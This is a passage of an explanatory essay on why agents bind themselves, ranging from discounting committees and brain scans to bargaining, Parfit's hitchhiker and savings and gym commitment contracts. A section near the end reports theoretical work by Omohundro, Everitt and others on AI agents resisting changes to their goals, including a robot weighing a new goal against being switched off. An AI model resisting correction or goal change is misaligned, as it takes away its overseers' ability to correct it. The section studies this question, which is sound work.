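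This is a good reason for a government or a family to let the weights change, but it doesn't show that a brain would do so. A brain would need to keep track of when each plan began, and the impatient member would have to lose influence just as its reward came within reach. Rachlin and Green's pigeons took the immediate grain whenever both rewards were available, even after long waits. If there is a committee inside a pigeon, its weights do not seem to adjust as consistency requires.

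### Choices that could expose a committee

A committee that votes would be easier to detect than one that averages. If a third member with a discount factor of 0.5 joins the two with factors of 0 and 1, and the three vote on the plans in the table, majorities prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A single evaluator that assigns a value to each plan could not choose in a circle like this. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist under majority rule whenever there are at least three members, no majority shares a discount factor, and the range of possible plans is unrestricted.

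A committee that averages assigns a value to each plan, so its preferences have no cycles at any given moment. If the committee is small, we might still tell it from a hyperbolic discounter by offering a reward that none of its members would wait for, such as 11 units one step after a reward of 10. Even the member with a factor of 0.9 values the 11 units at only 9.9 when the 10 units are available, so the committee of two will prefer the 10 units from any distance. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would prefer the 11 units whenever the smaller reward was more than nine steps away.

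This test would no longer tell the two apart if the committee had a member with a factor of 0.95, because that member would wait for the 11 units. We could then offer 10.5 units instead of 11, but adding a still more patient member would defeat that test too. At very long delays, a finite committee discounts at nearly the rate of its most patient member, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate keeps falling. So experiments can rule out particular small committees, but not a large one whose most patient members have factors close to 1.

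### How a simple learner could bind itself

In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, the neuroscientists Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) asked which mechanisms would let a simple learner bind itself. They compared four models based on temporal-difference learning, in which the learner stores an estimate of the value of each situation, or state. After every move, it corrects the old state's estimate using the reward it just received and the discounted estimate for the new state. It never has to look more than one move ahead, which suits exponential discounting.

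Their task has the same structure as Rachlin and Green's pigeon experiment. The learner starts in state P, where it chooses between states C and N, and it reaches the chosen state after 100 time steps. From C, it can get 10 units after one step or 50 units after 50 steps. From N, it can get only the 50 units after 50 steps, so choosing N is self-binding.

The ordinary hyperbolic formula with k = 1 predicts that the agent will bind itself. At C, the smaller reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger one 50/51 ≈ 0.98. At P, the smaller reward is worth 10/102 ≈ 0.10 and the larger one 50/151 ≈ 0.33.

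Three of the four models nevertheless failed to bind themselves. In these models, the learner keeps one estimate per state. At C, it usually takes the smaller reward and occasionally the larger one, so its estimate for C settles between their values, at about 4.3. Its estimate for N is 0.98. When choosing between C and N at P, the learner discounts both estimates over the same 100 steps. Dividing both by 101, for example, gives 0.043 for C and 0.010 for N, so it heads for C.

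Changing the discount rate would not help. If the learner discounts both estimates by a rule that keeps the larger one larger, it will choose N only if it would also choose the larger reward at C, and then it has no need to bind itself. All three models discount hyperbolically in simpler tasks, but not across two successive choices.

The fourth model is a committee of 1,000 exponential learners, each with its own estimates. At C, the committee preferred the smaller reward by about 5 to 1, but at P it preferred N by 2.3 to 1. Most of C's value came from impatient members, whose estimates shrank to almost nothing over the 100 steps, while most of N's came from patient members, whose estimates lasted. Every member that preferred the smaller reward at C also preferred C to N, so no individual member would have bound itself.

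For the committee to discount hyperbolically, its members have to keep separate value estimates as well as separate discount rates. In their earlier paper, Kurth-Nelson and Redish had the members share one set of estimates and divided a delay into a chain of one-step states. The members' discounts averaged one half at each step, so the committee discounted exponentially. After ten steps, a reward kept 1/1,024 of its value, compared with 1/11 under the hyperbola.

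Whether a committee bound itself also depended on a few very patient members. In one set of simulations, a committee of 1,000 bound itself and a committee of 100 did not, although their average discount curves looked almost the same. The most patient member of the smaller committee had a discount factor of 0.99, and raising it to 0.999 was enough to make that committee bind itself. A member with a factor of 0.99 discounts a reward 100 steps away by about 63%, while one with a factor of 0.999 discounts it by about 10%.

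Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that self-binding could be a sensitive test of how a brain discounts. It could test the shape of the discount curve, but it couldn't distinguish a committee from a single evaluator with the same slightly imperfect hyperbola, because both would make the same choices. As the committee grows, its choices become identical to those of the ordinary hyperbolic formula. The simulations are good evidence that a committee could produce self-binding without foresight, but they provide little reason to think that an animal that binds itself contains a committee.

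Kurth-Nelson and Redish acknowledge that a learner could also succeed by looking ahead or by tracking the time until each reward. They propose ways to tell learned habits from foresight. A habit should need repeated experience, whereas an agent that looks ahead could bind itself in a situation it has never met. Distraction should not affect a habit, but it would probably make an agent that relies on foresight bind itself less often. These tests concern how the agent reaches its decision, so even a clear result would not establish how many evaluators it has.

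A later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012), describes a different way that several systems could produce a reversal. A deliberative system might prefer the larger reward throughout, while an automatic tendency to approach nearby rewards adds to the value of the smaller one when it is close. That tendency is inactive well in advance, so the deliberative system can choose N unopposed. The two conflict only when the smaller reward is near, whereas the members of the exponential committee always disagree.

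### A single evaluator with one more number

In *Discounting of reward sequences* (2014), Zarr, Alexander and Brown disputed that only the committee could bind itself. Alexander and Brown had developed one of the three models that failed. In it, the learner calculates the value of a state as VR/(V + R), where V is the value of the next state and R is the average reward on a trial. If every trial gives a reward of 50 units, that reward is worth 25 one step away, 16.7 two steps away and 12.5 three steps away, which is a hyperbola. The method works because comparing V with R shows how far away the reward is, but a single average gives the wrong answer when different choices lead to different rewards.

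Zarr and colleagues report that a small change lets this model bind itself, although they did not publish the simulations. They let R stand for the reward still to come on a trial rather than the total. If this means the reward the learner can expect from its current state, we can check the idea with the numbers from Kurth-Nelson and Redish's task. A learner that usually takes the smaller reward at C expects about 16.6 units there and 50 at N. Applying the formula over 100 steps reduces C's value from 4.3 to about 0.16, but N's only from 0.98 to 0.33, so the learner should choose N.

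The revised learner keeps two numbers for each state, its value and the reward still to come. Two states with the same value can therefore lose value at different rates, so the earlier argument doesn't apply to this learner. A committee of 1,000 is one way to store the extra information, but one additional number may be enough.

Zarr and colleagues then looked for a behavioural difference between the models. In the committee, each reward in a series loses value independently of the others. In Alexander and Brown's model, a reward is worth more if there are other rewards near it. The experimenters asked 25 people to choose between an immediate sum and either one later payment or three payments of $1,000, spaced one or five years apart. The first payment came between three months and seven years later. All the money was hypothetical. The experimenters adjusted the immediate sum over 14 choices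 to estimate how much each schedule was worth to each person.

Independent discounting fitted the answers better than the model proposed by Alexander and Brown, who were two of the researchers. The average difference was small (324.6 against 327.0, where lower scores mean a better fit) but consistent enough across people to be statistically significant. The answers were noisy, and the exponential model was the best fit for more individuals than any other model, 7 of the 25.

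However, a single evaluator would also discount payments independently if it applied the hyperbolic formula to each one and added up the results. Zarr and colleagues used that formula to represent the committee because the two predict the same behaviour. Their experiment therefore counts against one single-evaluator model but cannot distinguish the committee from the simplest such model.

### Can brain scans find the committee?

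If we can't tell the two apart by their choices, we might look inside the brain. A 2004 study by McClure and colleagues suggested that an impatient system competes with a patient one. They scanned 14 people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Some regions, including the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, were more active when one of the payments was available that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active in all the choices, whatever the delay. When people could have had a payment immediately but chose the later one, this second group was more active than the first.

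The researchers linked the regions that respond to immediate money to β in the beta-delta model, and the other group of regions to δ. The two groups would be a committee of two, with the first as the impatient member.

But a single hyperbolic evaluator also values money more when it is available now. A region that tracked only the value of the options would therefore be more active when one was immediate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know whether the supposedly impatient regions also respond to the value of delayed rewards.

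Kable and Glimcher (2007) found that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value people placed on delayed money, as inferred from their choices. McClure and colleagues had assigned these regions, among others, to the impatient system. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (2010), Kable and Glimcher again found activity that corresponded to the value of both immediate and delayed rewards. They concluded that a small number of areas serve as a "final common pathway" through which these values guide choice.

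In *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, Glimcher, Kable and Louie gave ten people between 576 and 720 choices each and found that their behaviour differed significantly from the predictions of inner-conflict models. The results also fit poorly with the standard hyperbolic account. Kable and Glimcher propose instead that value falls hyperbolically with the delay after the soonest reward on offer, not with the delay from the present. Adding a week to both options would then leave the preference between them unchanged. People who discounted this way would not have the reversal that is supposed to make them bind themselves.

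Kurth-Nelson and Redish replied that a hyperbolic signal in a brain scan does not rule out a committee. Scans average activity over many cells and over time, so a mixture of exponential signals could look like one hyperbola. Even if the signal in a region really is hyperbolic, exponential evaluators elsewhere in the brain could feed into it. A committee has to combine its members' valuations somewhere before the agent can act, so we would expect a final common pathway under either theory. They also cited a 2004 study by Saori Tanaka and colleagues, in which different areas of the striatum corresponded to different discount rates.

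Zarr and colleagues answered that those areas might each discount hyperbolically, since a mixture of hyperbolic curves would lead to much the same behaviour. In 2014 they considered it an open question whether the brain maintains a range of exponential valuations, and where it would combine them. The imaging evidence is thus stronger against McClure and colleagues' division into one system for immediate rewards and another for all rewards than against committees in general. The case for a committee would be stronger if recordings showed individual cells discounting exponentially at different rates, and if there were signs that the brain combines their signals before making a choice.

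## When would an agent with one consistent goal bind itself?

The standard argument that an agent with fixed preferences never gains by giving up an option depends on two assumptions. The agent must always pick the best option, and the set of options must affect only what it can pick. Either assumption can be false. The second fails, for example, if a shopkeeper arranges not to know the combination to her own safe and robbers become less likely to target her, as they may.

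Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), a study of why people limit their own choices, separates people's reasons for self-binding from the devices they use. The reasons include passion, discounting and dealings with other people. Passion can also be a device, because people bind themselves against anger but sometimes commit themselves to anger to get their way. Elster admits that he has nothing like a systematic account. Some of his reasons, such as discounting that makes preferences reverse, involve conflict across time, but others would apply just as well to an agent that wanted the same thing all along.

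### Influencing other people

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, she may hold out for nearly that much. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. If the seller understands this and would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, she will sell. The buyer has saved up to $4,000 by making some of his own options worse, and he wanted a low price throughout.

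Schelling also mentions burning bridges. An enemy who can see that an army has no way to retreat may decide not to attack. But a general might also burn the bridge because he expects to panic and order a retreat he would regret. To find out which reason he has, we could check whether he cares if the enemy knows. Burning the bridge to deter an attack is like the buyer's bet, which Schelling calls "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. A general who was worried only about his own nerve would be willing to burn the bridge even if the enemy couldn't see it.

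The same check works for devices that protect people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. The sign discourages robbers, who would gain nothing by threatening the driver. A driver who was afraid of stealing the cargo himself would want the lock but not need the sign.

A promise can require self-binding too. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that she will inform on him. She would gladly promise not to, but he has no reason to believe her. Her only way to get out is to make the promise believable by making herself vulnerable to him. She could confess to something he could use to blackmail her, or do something incriminating in front of him.

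Strategic binding can fail because of what the other party does. If the seller has meanwhile bound herself to accept no less than $19,000, there will be no sale. She could also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. A buyer who understands this will look for a third party the seller can't reach. Someone guarding against his own change of mind instead needs a third party he can't talk into releasing him.

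These differences are hard to observe. Union officials often stir up their members before wage negotiations, and one plausible purpose is to show management that the officials could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. But Schelling cautions that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, intuitively or by accident.

### Are constitutions a form of self-binding?

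In politics, it can be unclear whether the people who impose a restriction are the ones it restricts. Many writers have argued that a nation adopts a constitution to protect itself from its own tendency to make unwise decisions. According to *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza compared political precommitment to individual precommitment, and cited Persian kings who could not repeal established laws.

Elster was once sympathetic to the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making, but a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip helped change his mind: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the earlier idea. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election might vote to require a two-thirds majority for new taxes. Although the rule limits the country as a whole, the party has mainly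 limited its opponents' options.

The question is still open. *Constitutional precommitment* (2009) tries to reopen a dispute between Stephen Holmes and Jeremy Waldron. Holmes had defended judicially enforced constitutional limits as restrictions that democratic communities impose on themselves, and according to the paper, most scholars thought Waldron had refuted him. Seip's remark also applies to the committee of exponential discounters, in which patient members restrain impatient ones. We can call that self-binding if we count the committee, rather than each member, as the agent.

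### Parfit's hitchhiker

Self-binding can also help an agent dealing with someone who predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger stops, and he offers her a large reward if she drives him home, where he keeps his money. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him than not paying. She can tell he won't pay, so she leaves him in the desert.

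Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million to him and the reward is $1,000. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. When the man gets home, paying can't cause him to have been rescued, so a causal decision theorist keeps the $1,000. By the same theory, he should bind himself in the desert if he can. If a contract fined him $2,000 for not paying, he would later prefer to pay, and the driver would see this and take him home. The contract would leave him $999,000 better off.

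The contract is worth signing even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. If she predicts correctly with probability p, a man who will pay can expect 999,000p, and one who won't can expect 1,000,000(1 − p). The first amount is larger when p is above about 0.50025.

Parfit argues that the man can't just decide in the desert that he will pay, because he knows he never does what will be worse for him, and he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. Some philosophers disagree and think a rational person can resolve to pay and then follow through, so that only an irresolute person needs a device.

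Others have instead proposed logical decision theory. Roughly speaking, an agent following it chooses as if its choice also settled what an accurate predictor would have predicted, so it pays once it is home, even without a contract. *Is CDT with precommitment enough*, a forum post, asks whether we need this theory if a causal decision theorist can simply precommit. One difficulty it raises is that people usually can't move a decision completely from the future into the present. Someone who has "precommitted" to washing the dishes tomorrow will still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them.

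Precommitment also has to come before the prediction. If the driver relied only on an opinion she formed when she interviewed the man last week, signing a contract now couldn't change that opinion, so a causal decision theorist would not sign. A logical decision theorist would still intend to pay, because he would treat last week's prediction as depending on the same choice. Two agents with the same goal may therefore differ in whether they bind themselves because they follow different decision theories.

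We could test for this reason for self-binding by varying how well the driver predicts. The man should want the contract if her predictions are good, and lose interest if she starts picking people up at random. Someone who binds himself because his preferences will reverse should want a binding device even if nobody is predicting him.

### Is the hitchhiker time-inconsistent?

By the usual definition, the hitchhiker is time-inconsistent, because he will predictably want to abandon his plan without having learned anything he hadn't planned for. In the desert, his best available plan is to get a ride and pay for it. Once he is home, he wants to keep the money. He has learned that he is safe, but he had already assumed this when he planned to pay.

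But his ranking of the outcomes never changes. Both in the desert and at home, he prefers a free ride to a paid one, and a paid one to being left behind. He plans to pay only because the driver won't give him a free ride. If an ambulance were certain to pick him up whether or not he intended to pay, he could plan in the desert not to pay, and would gladly keep to that plan at home.

When Strotz chose in September to spread his salary over twelve months, he objected to his later self spending July's money in April, even if nobody else ever found out or cared. The hitchhiker in the desert, by contrast, has nothing against keeping the money and objects only to the driver being able to tell that he will.

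So the hitchhiker is time-inconsistent, but he has no conflict across time in the sense of disagreeing with himself about which outcomes are better. His plan and his later choice diverge because he judges each by its effects, and the effects differ. In the desert, planning to pay gets him rescued, while at home, paying only costs him money. Elster likewise distinguishes time-inconsistency that comes from discounting from the kind that comes from strategic behaviour. If an agent makes a plan, binds itself to it and later tries to escape, that alone therefore doesn't show that its preferences have changed.

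One could reply that an agent with a rational plan should regard carrying it out as rational too, in which case the hitchhiker at home is making a mistake. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view of this kind, which Parfit (2001) rejected in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In Parfit's example, two people on a desert island cannot hide their intentions, and the first tries to enslave the second by threatening to set off a bomb. The second might do well to become someone who ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. But if a threat came anyway, ignoring it could get them both killed. Parfit concludes that a disposition can be worth having even when acting on it is not rational.

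### Guarding against mistakes

An agent that expects to make mistakes can gain by removing options it would never choose deliberately. A pharmacist might remove a drug from her shelf because its bottle looks like another's, even though she has never been tempted to dispense the wrong one. Suppose that dispensing the right drug is worth 10 to her, dispensing the wrong one is worth −90, and she confuses them once in a thousand times. Keeping both on the shelf is then worth 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.9, so she would give up as much as 0.1 to have the wrong one removed.

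An agent with one consistent goal might also limit its options to save time deliberating or to avoid interruptions. If a diner spends ten seconds considering each dish on a menu of thirty, a menu of six will save her four minutes. If her favourite is usually among the six, she may prefer the short menu even though nothing on the long one tempts her. She might also turn off her phone so that a call won't make her lose track of what she was reading.

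An "Are you sure?" prompt would help distinguish mistakes from temptation. Someone who has pressed the wrong button can then correct herself, but someone who wants a second slice of cake will just answer yes. An agent that binds itself to avoid mistakes should lose interest in doing so once the prompt is available. It should also care how easily it could confuse two options, even when the wrong one has no appeal.

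Self-binding against anger is harder to classify. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning the civil war, came upon letters to his rival Pompey from men who had opposed Caesar or stayed neutral. He burned them to avoid any chance of becoming angry. He was guarding against mistakes if anger would have made him misjudge which punishments served his aims, but against a change in those aims if it would have made him want revenge for its own sake.

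Mistakes can be especially costly for an agent that can rewrite its own decision rule or goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that discounts exponentially and chooses actions that may fall short of the best by up to ε. They proved that after t steps of possible self-modification, the value it loses from then on can be as large as

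min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is its discount factor per step and 1/(1 − γ) is the most it could ever obtain. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.03 after ten steps and 1.7 after fifty. After 67 steps, it reaches the maximum of 10.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At this discount rate, a loss of 1.7 that is fifty steps away counts for about 0.01 today, so a modification that causes it is within the agent's margin of error. The bound describes the worst case, and most such agents might do much better. Tětek and colleagues also found that the loss does not grow in this way if the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong goal or the wrong discount rate.

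An agent that knew this would have little reason to lock itself out of its own code. At the start, it values the loss at no more than 0.01, so it would give up at most that much for the lock. The people who will depend on the agent fifty steps later have a much stronger reason to want one.

### Protecting a goal from change

In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit a large estate. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. If his ideals would fade simply with time, he has a conflict across time. But he might be steadfast by nature and expect his relatives to hire a hypnotist to change his mind. The document would then protect a consistent goal from interference,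 much as Odysseus' ropes would if the Sirens' song acted like a drug.

The best-known argument of this kind in AI theory comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would start to work against its original goal. An agent that judges possible futures by its present goal will therefore usually try to keep that goal. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, but it follows from having a goal and does not require a separate source of motivation.

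Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible. If someone tried to make it care about checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it would play 100 games of chess a day with its present goal, and 50 games each of chess and checkers with the new one. It might be content with this after the change. But it has to decide beforehand, by its present goal, and the change would mean 50 fewer games of chess a day.

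Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that this argument depends on how the agent evaluates the future. In their example, a chess-playing program discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score. They compared three types of agent:

| Agent | Which goal it uses to judge the future | Whether it takes account of how the change would affect its behaviour | Whether it makes the change |
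|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Yes |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Yes | No |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever, so it makes the change. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep playing good chess whatever happens to its goal, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win, which is bad according to its present goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any change it makes to itself will leave its choices just as good when judged by its original goal.

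Under this theorem, a realistic agent has no reason to bind itself against its own future decisions. It would never make a harmful change, so it would give up nothing for a lock that prevented one. An agent needs such a lock only if it might make mistakes, as in Tětek and colleagues' model, or if somebody else could change its goal, a possibility that Everitt and colleagues left out. We could tell these two reasons apart by blocking everyone else's access to the agent's code. The agent would then keep giving something up for the lock only if it feared its own mistakes.

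### When an agent would accept a new goal

Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the rest of the world doesn't react to changes in the agent's goal. This is often false when other agents are involved, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that exceptions to goal preservation arise especially in such situations. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and lets potential attackers know. If this deters them, the agent never has to act on the new desire, and it achieves its old goal better than if it had kept that goal unchanged. It resembles Schelling's house-buyer, except that it changes what it wants instead of placing a bet.

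An agent may also accept a new goal because the alternative is worse. For the chess robot, 50 games a day is worse than 100 but better than being switched off. Omohundro suggests that a defeated military system might agree to a change that preserved some of its original goals, and that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products. He also mentions two odder exceptions in his 2008 talk. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, or it might save storage space by deleting a part of its goal it never expected to need.

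Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. On their view, if the robot gives up chess, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue, so it has not been irrational about means and ends. A reader objected on the forum LessWrong that this seems to be a dispute about words, since we can still worry about an agent that cares about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. The timing problem does matter for an agent that just loses interest in its goal, but it matters less for Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which still has its old goal when it decides whether to accept a new one.

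Even an agent that does evaluate the change by its present goals may not resist it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires, but no guarantee that an agent would do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The paper makes this point about self-preservation, but it applies to goal preservation too. For example, a robot that wants to play chess but cares more about doing what its owner asks might let her teach it to love checkers.

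## Do people who accept commitment devices have the conflict these are meant to reveal?

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) describes one of the best-known successes of a commitment device. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, on a savings account in which clients chose a date or a savings goal and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so clients got nothing extra for accepting the restriction. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked cash box to which only the bank had the key.

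A month earlier, clients had answered a survey that included hypothetical choices between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 28% were more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, while about 20% were more impatient about the distant payments. Women who were more impatient about immediate money were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account, although this difference was only marginally significant. Among men, the difference was under 5 points and could easily be due to chance. Answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open an account.

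After a year, clients who had been offered the account had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 80% of their average balance at the start. The gain came from a minority, because half of the new accounts never grew beyond the 100-peso minimum opening deposit. When 110 of the accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money where it was, although Strotz expected people to regret their commitments at least for a while.

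These results suggest that some clients wanted protection from their own spending, but they don't show which kind of conflict those clients had. Ashraf and colleagues point out that both temptation and hyperbolic discounting would make people want the account. Some women may also have wanted to keep money away from their husbands. Married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open an account, which counts against this explanation. But most single women in the Philippines live with their extended families, and keeping money from relatives who ask for it is an equally good reason to want a locked account.

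### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

People might also accept a commitment device just because someone offers it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this by offering 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest some contracts that rewarded going more and others that rewarded going less. In one question, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never pay more than the certain one, so a member with no self-control problem had no reason to prefer it. In another question, they chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer. Most members also answered the same questions with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

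| Threshold | Chose the contract for more visits | Chose the contract for fewer visits | Chose "fewer" among those who chose "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Of the members who were willing to lose $80 for going fewer than 12 times, 43% were also willing to lose $80 for going 12 times or more. A member might want one of these contracts to restrain herself, but it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make her want both. If the researchers had offered only the contracts for more visits, the experiment would have looked like another success, because about half the members chose the 12-visit contract, and getting it raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who wanted it.

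Carrera and colleagues checked whether members had misread the questions. Few failed the attention and comprehension tests, and excluding those who did lowered demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Members who expected to visit often also thought they were likely to meet the "more" target and unlikely to stay under the "fewer" limit, so they seem to have understood the difference. Low attendance was not the only reason people chose the "fewer" contracts, since members who expected to exceed the limit by several visits were nearly as likely to choose them.

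The researchers also measured time-inconsistency in another way. Suppose a member expects to visit eight times. If she cares only about the money, an extra dollar per visit is worth about $8 to her. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 suggests that she values having a reason to go. For each extra dollar per visit, members would pay $1.20 more than the money was worth to them, by a conservative estimate. Carrera and colleagues calculate that members valued each additional future visit at $1.78. So members did, on average, see themselves as having a problem, although we can't tell whether they expected their preferences to reverse or expected a planner to lose to a doer.

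The contracts were poor at identifying the members with this problem. Those whose premium was one standard deviation higher were only about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a "more" contract. Randomly chosen members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by one visit a week. This made their forecasts more realistic and raised their average premium from about $0.66 to about $2. Demand for the contracts should also have risen if people choose them because they know they are time-inconsistent, but it fell by 8 percentage points.

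### How mistakes create demand

A small number of mistakes can create a lot of apparent demand. In Carrera and colleagues' example, 5% of people want a contract, but everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5% of people choose the contract because they want it, and 9.5% choose it by mistake. In total, 14% accept the contract, and about two-thirds of them don't want it. The mistakes don't cancel out, because far more people can wrongly accept than can wrongly refuse.

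Mistakes alone can make people who choose one contract more likely to choose the other, but only if some people are more prone to mistakes than others. Suppose nobody wants either contract, half the members refuse both, and the other half answer at random. A quarter of all members will then choose each contract, but half of those who choose one will also choose the other. The pattern is weaker in the gym results, where 31% of all members chose the 12-visit "fewer" contract, compared with 43% of those who had chosen "more". The same pattern would appear if some people like to say yes, or assume that researchers would only offer them something worthwhile.

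The amounts people would pay for an extra dollar per visit are more reliable when averaged. A member can name a figure that is too high or too low, so random errors tend to cancel out.

Mistakes probably don't account for all of the demand. At every threshold, more than half of those who chose "more" refused "fewer". These people did not have higher premiums than other members, though we might expect them to be the ones with a real self-control problem. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their measures could hide a link, and that people might choose more carefully if more were at stake. Experience may also help. They cite a study of data-entry workers by Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which those who chose commitment contracts tended to show signs of time-inconsistency, but only after they had used the contracts repeatedly.

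### When a change of mind is not a preference reversal

To find out whether people who bind themselves have preferences that reverse, researchers need a good measure of reversal. They often look for people who make a plan and then abandon it. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack when they ordered a week in advance. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20% chose a healthy snack.

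Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, showed that a group of consistent people could behave the same way. In their example, everyone has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 units. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel should order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel.

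A week ahead, about 50% of the group order the healthy snack: all of the 38% and a fifth of the others. On the day, when everyone knows how they feel, only 20% choose it. About 30% of the group have switched to the unhealthy snack, and nobody has switched the other way. These people have learned something new since they ordered, so their preferences have not reversed in the sense used here, even though the change looks like a loss of self-control.

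This example is part of a more general result. Suppose the options lie on a scale, such as how much work to do today, and a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Even if researchers know exactly how she ranks the options in advance and how often she has each ranking later, they can rule out consistency only if she prefers one option to another in advance and then has the opposite preference every time. For example, someone who always orders an apple in advance but chooses crisps on 99 days out of 100 could still be consistent if her preference for the apple on the remaining day is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for crisps on each of the other days.

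That is possible but not very likely, so experiments like Read and van Leeuwen's can still be evidence of preference reversal. The strength of that evidence depends on how much people learn between the two choices, which the experimenters usually don't know. Strack and Taubinsky illustrate this with someone who plans to divide a task equally between two days but on average does only 45% of it on the first. Depending on what we assume she learns and how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant, the estimate of β in the beta-delta model can be anything from 0.15, an extreme preference for the present, to 8.17, a preference for the future.

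Data on commitment can suggest that some people are time-inconsistent, but in general they don't let researchers measure that inconsistency. A consistent person who didn't know how she would feel would not want to give up the unhealthy snack, because four times out of five she will be glad to have the choice. So if people who switch snacks also bind themselves, they are probably not all consistent. But some of them may have accepted the commitment device by mistake, and some who refuse it may have reversing preferences and still want to keep their options open. Strack and Taubinsky also point out that even among the people who accept, researchers don't know how much of the switching comes from new information.

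People may also change their minds because they are short of money. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked students how much they would need in a week to give up $100 today, and how much they would need in five weeks to give up $100 in four. Four weeks later, when the second $100 was available immediately, he asked about it again. A one-day survey, like the one in the Philippines, would have only the first two answers. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 51 gave different answers to the first two questions, but 15 of them kept to their plan four weeks later. Of the 66 who gave the same answer to both, 25 later changed their minds. If even a $1 difference counts, a one-day survey would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students.

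Of the 37 students who had become more impatient than they planned, 18 had taken every immediate payment on one of the lists that offered them. Halevy thinks these students may have needed cash. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money has learned something new, so becoming more impatient for that reason would not be a preference reversal either. The errors in one-day surveys could also make a real link between preference reversals and commitment look weaker than it is. The weak link in the Philippines is therefore hard to interpret.

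### Putting a price on a change of mind

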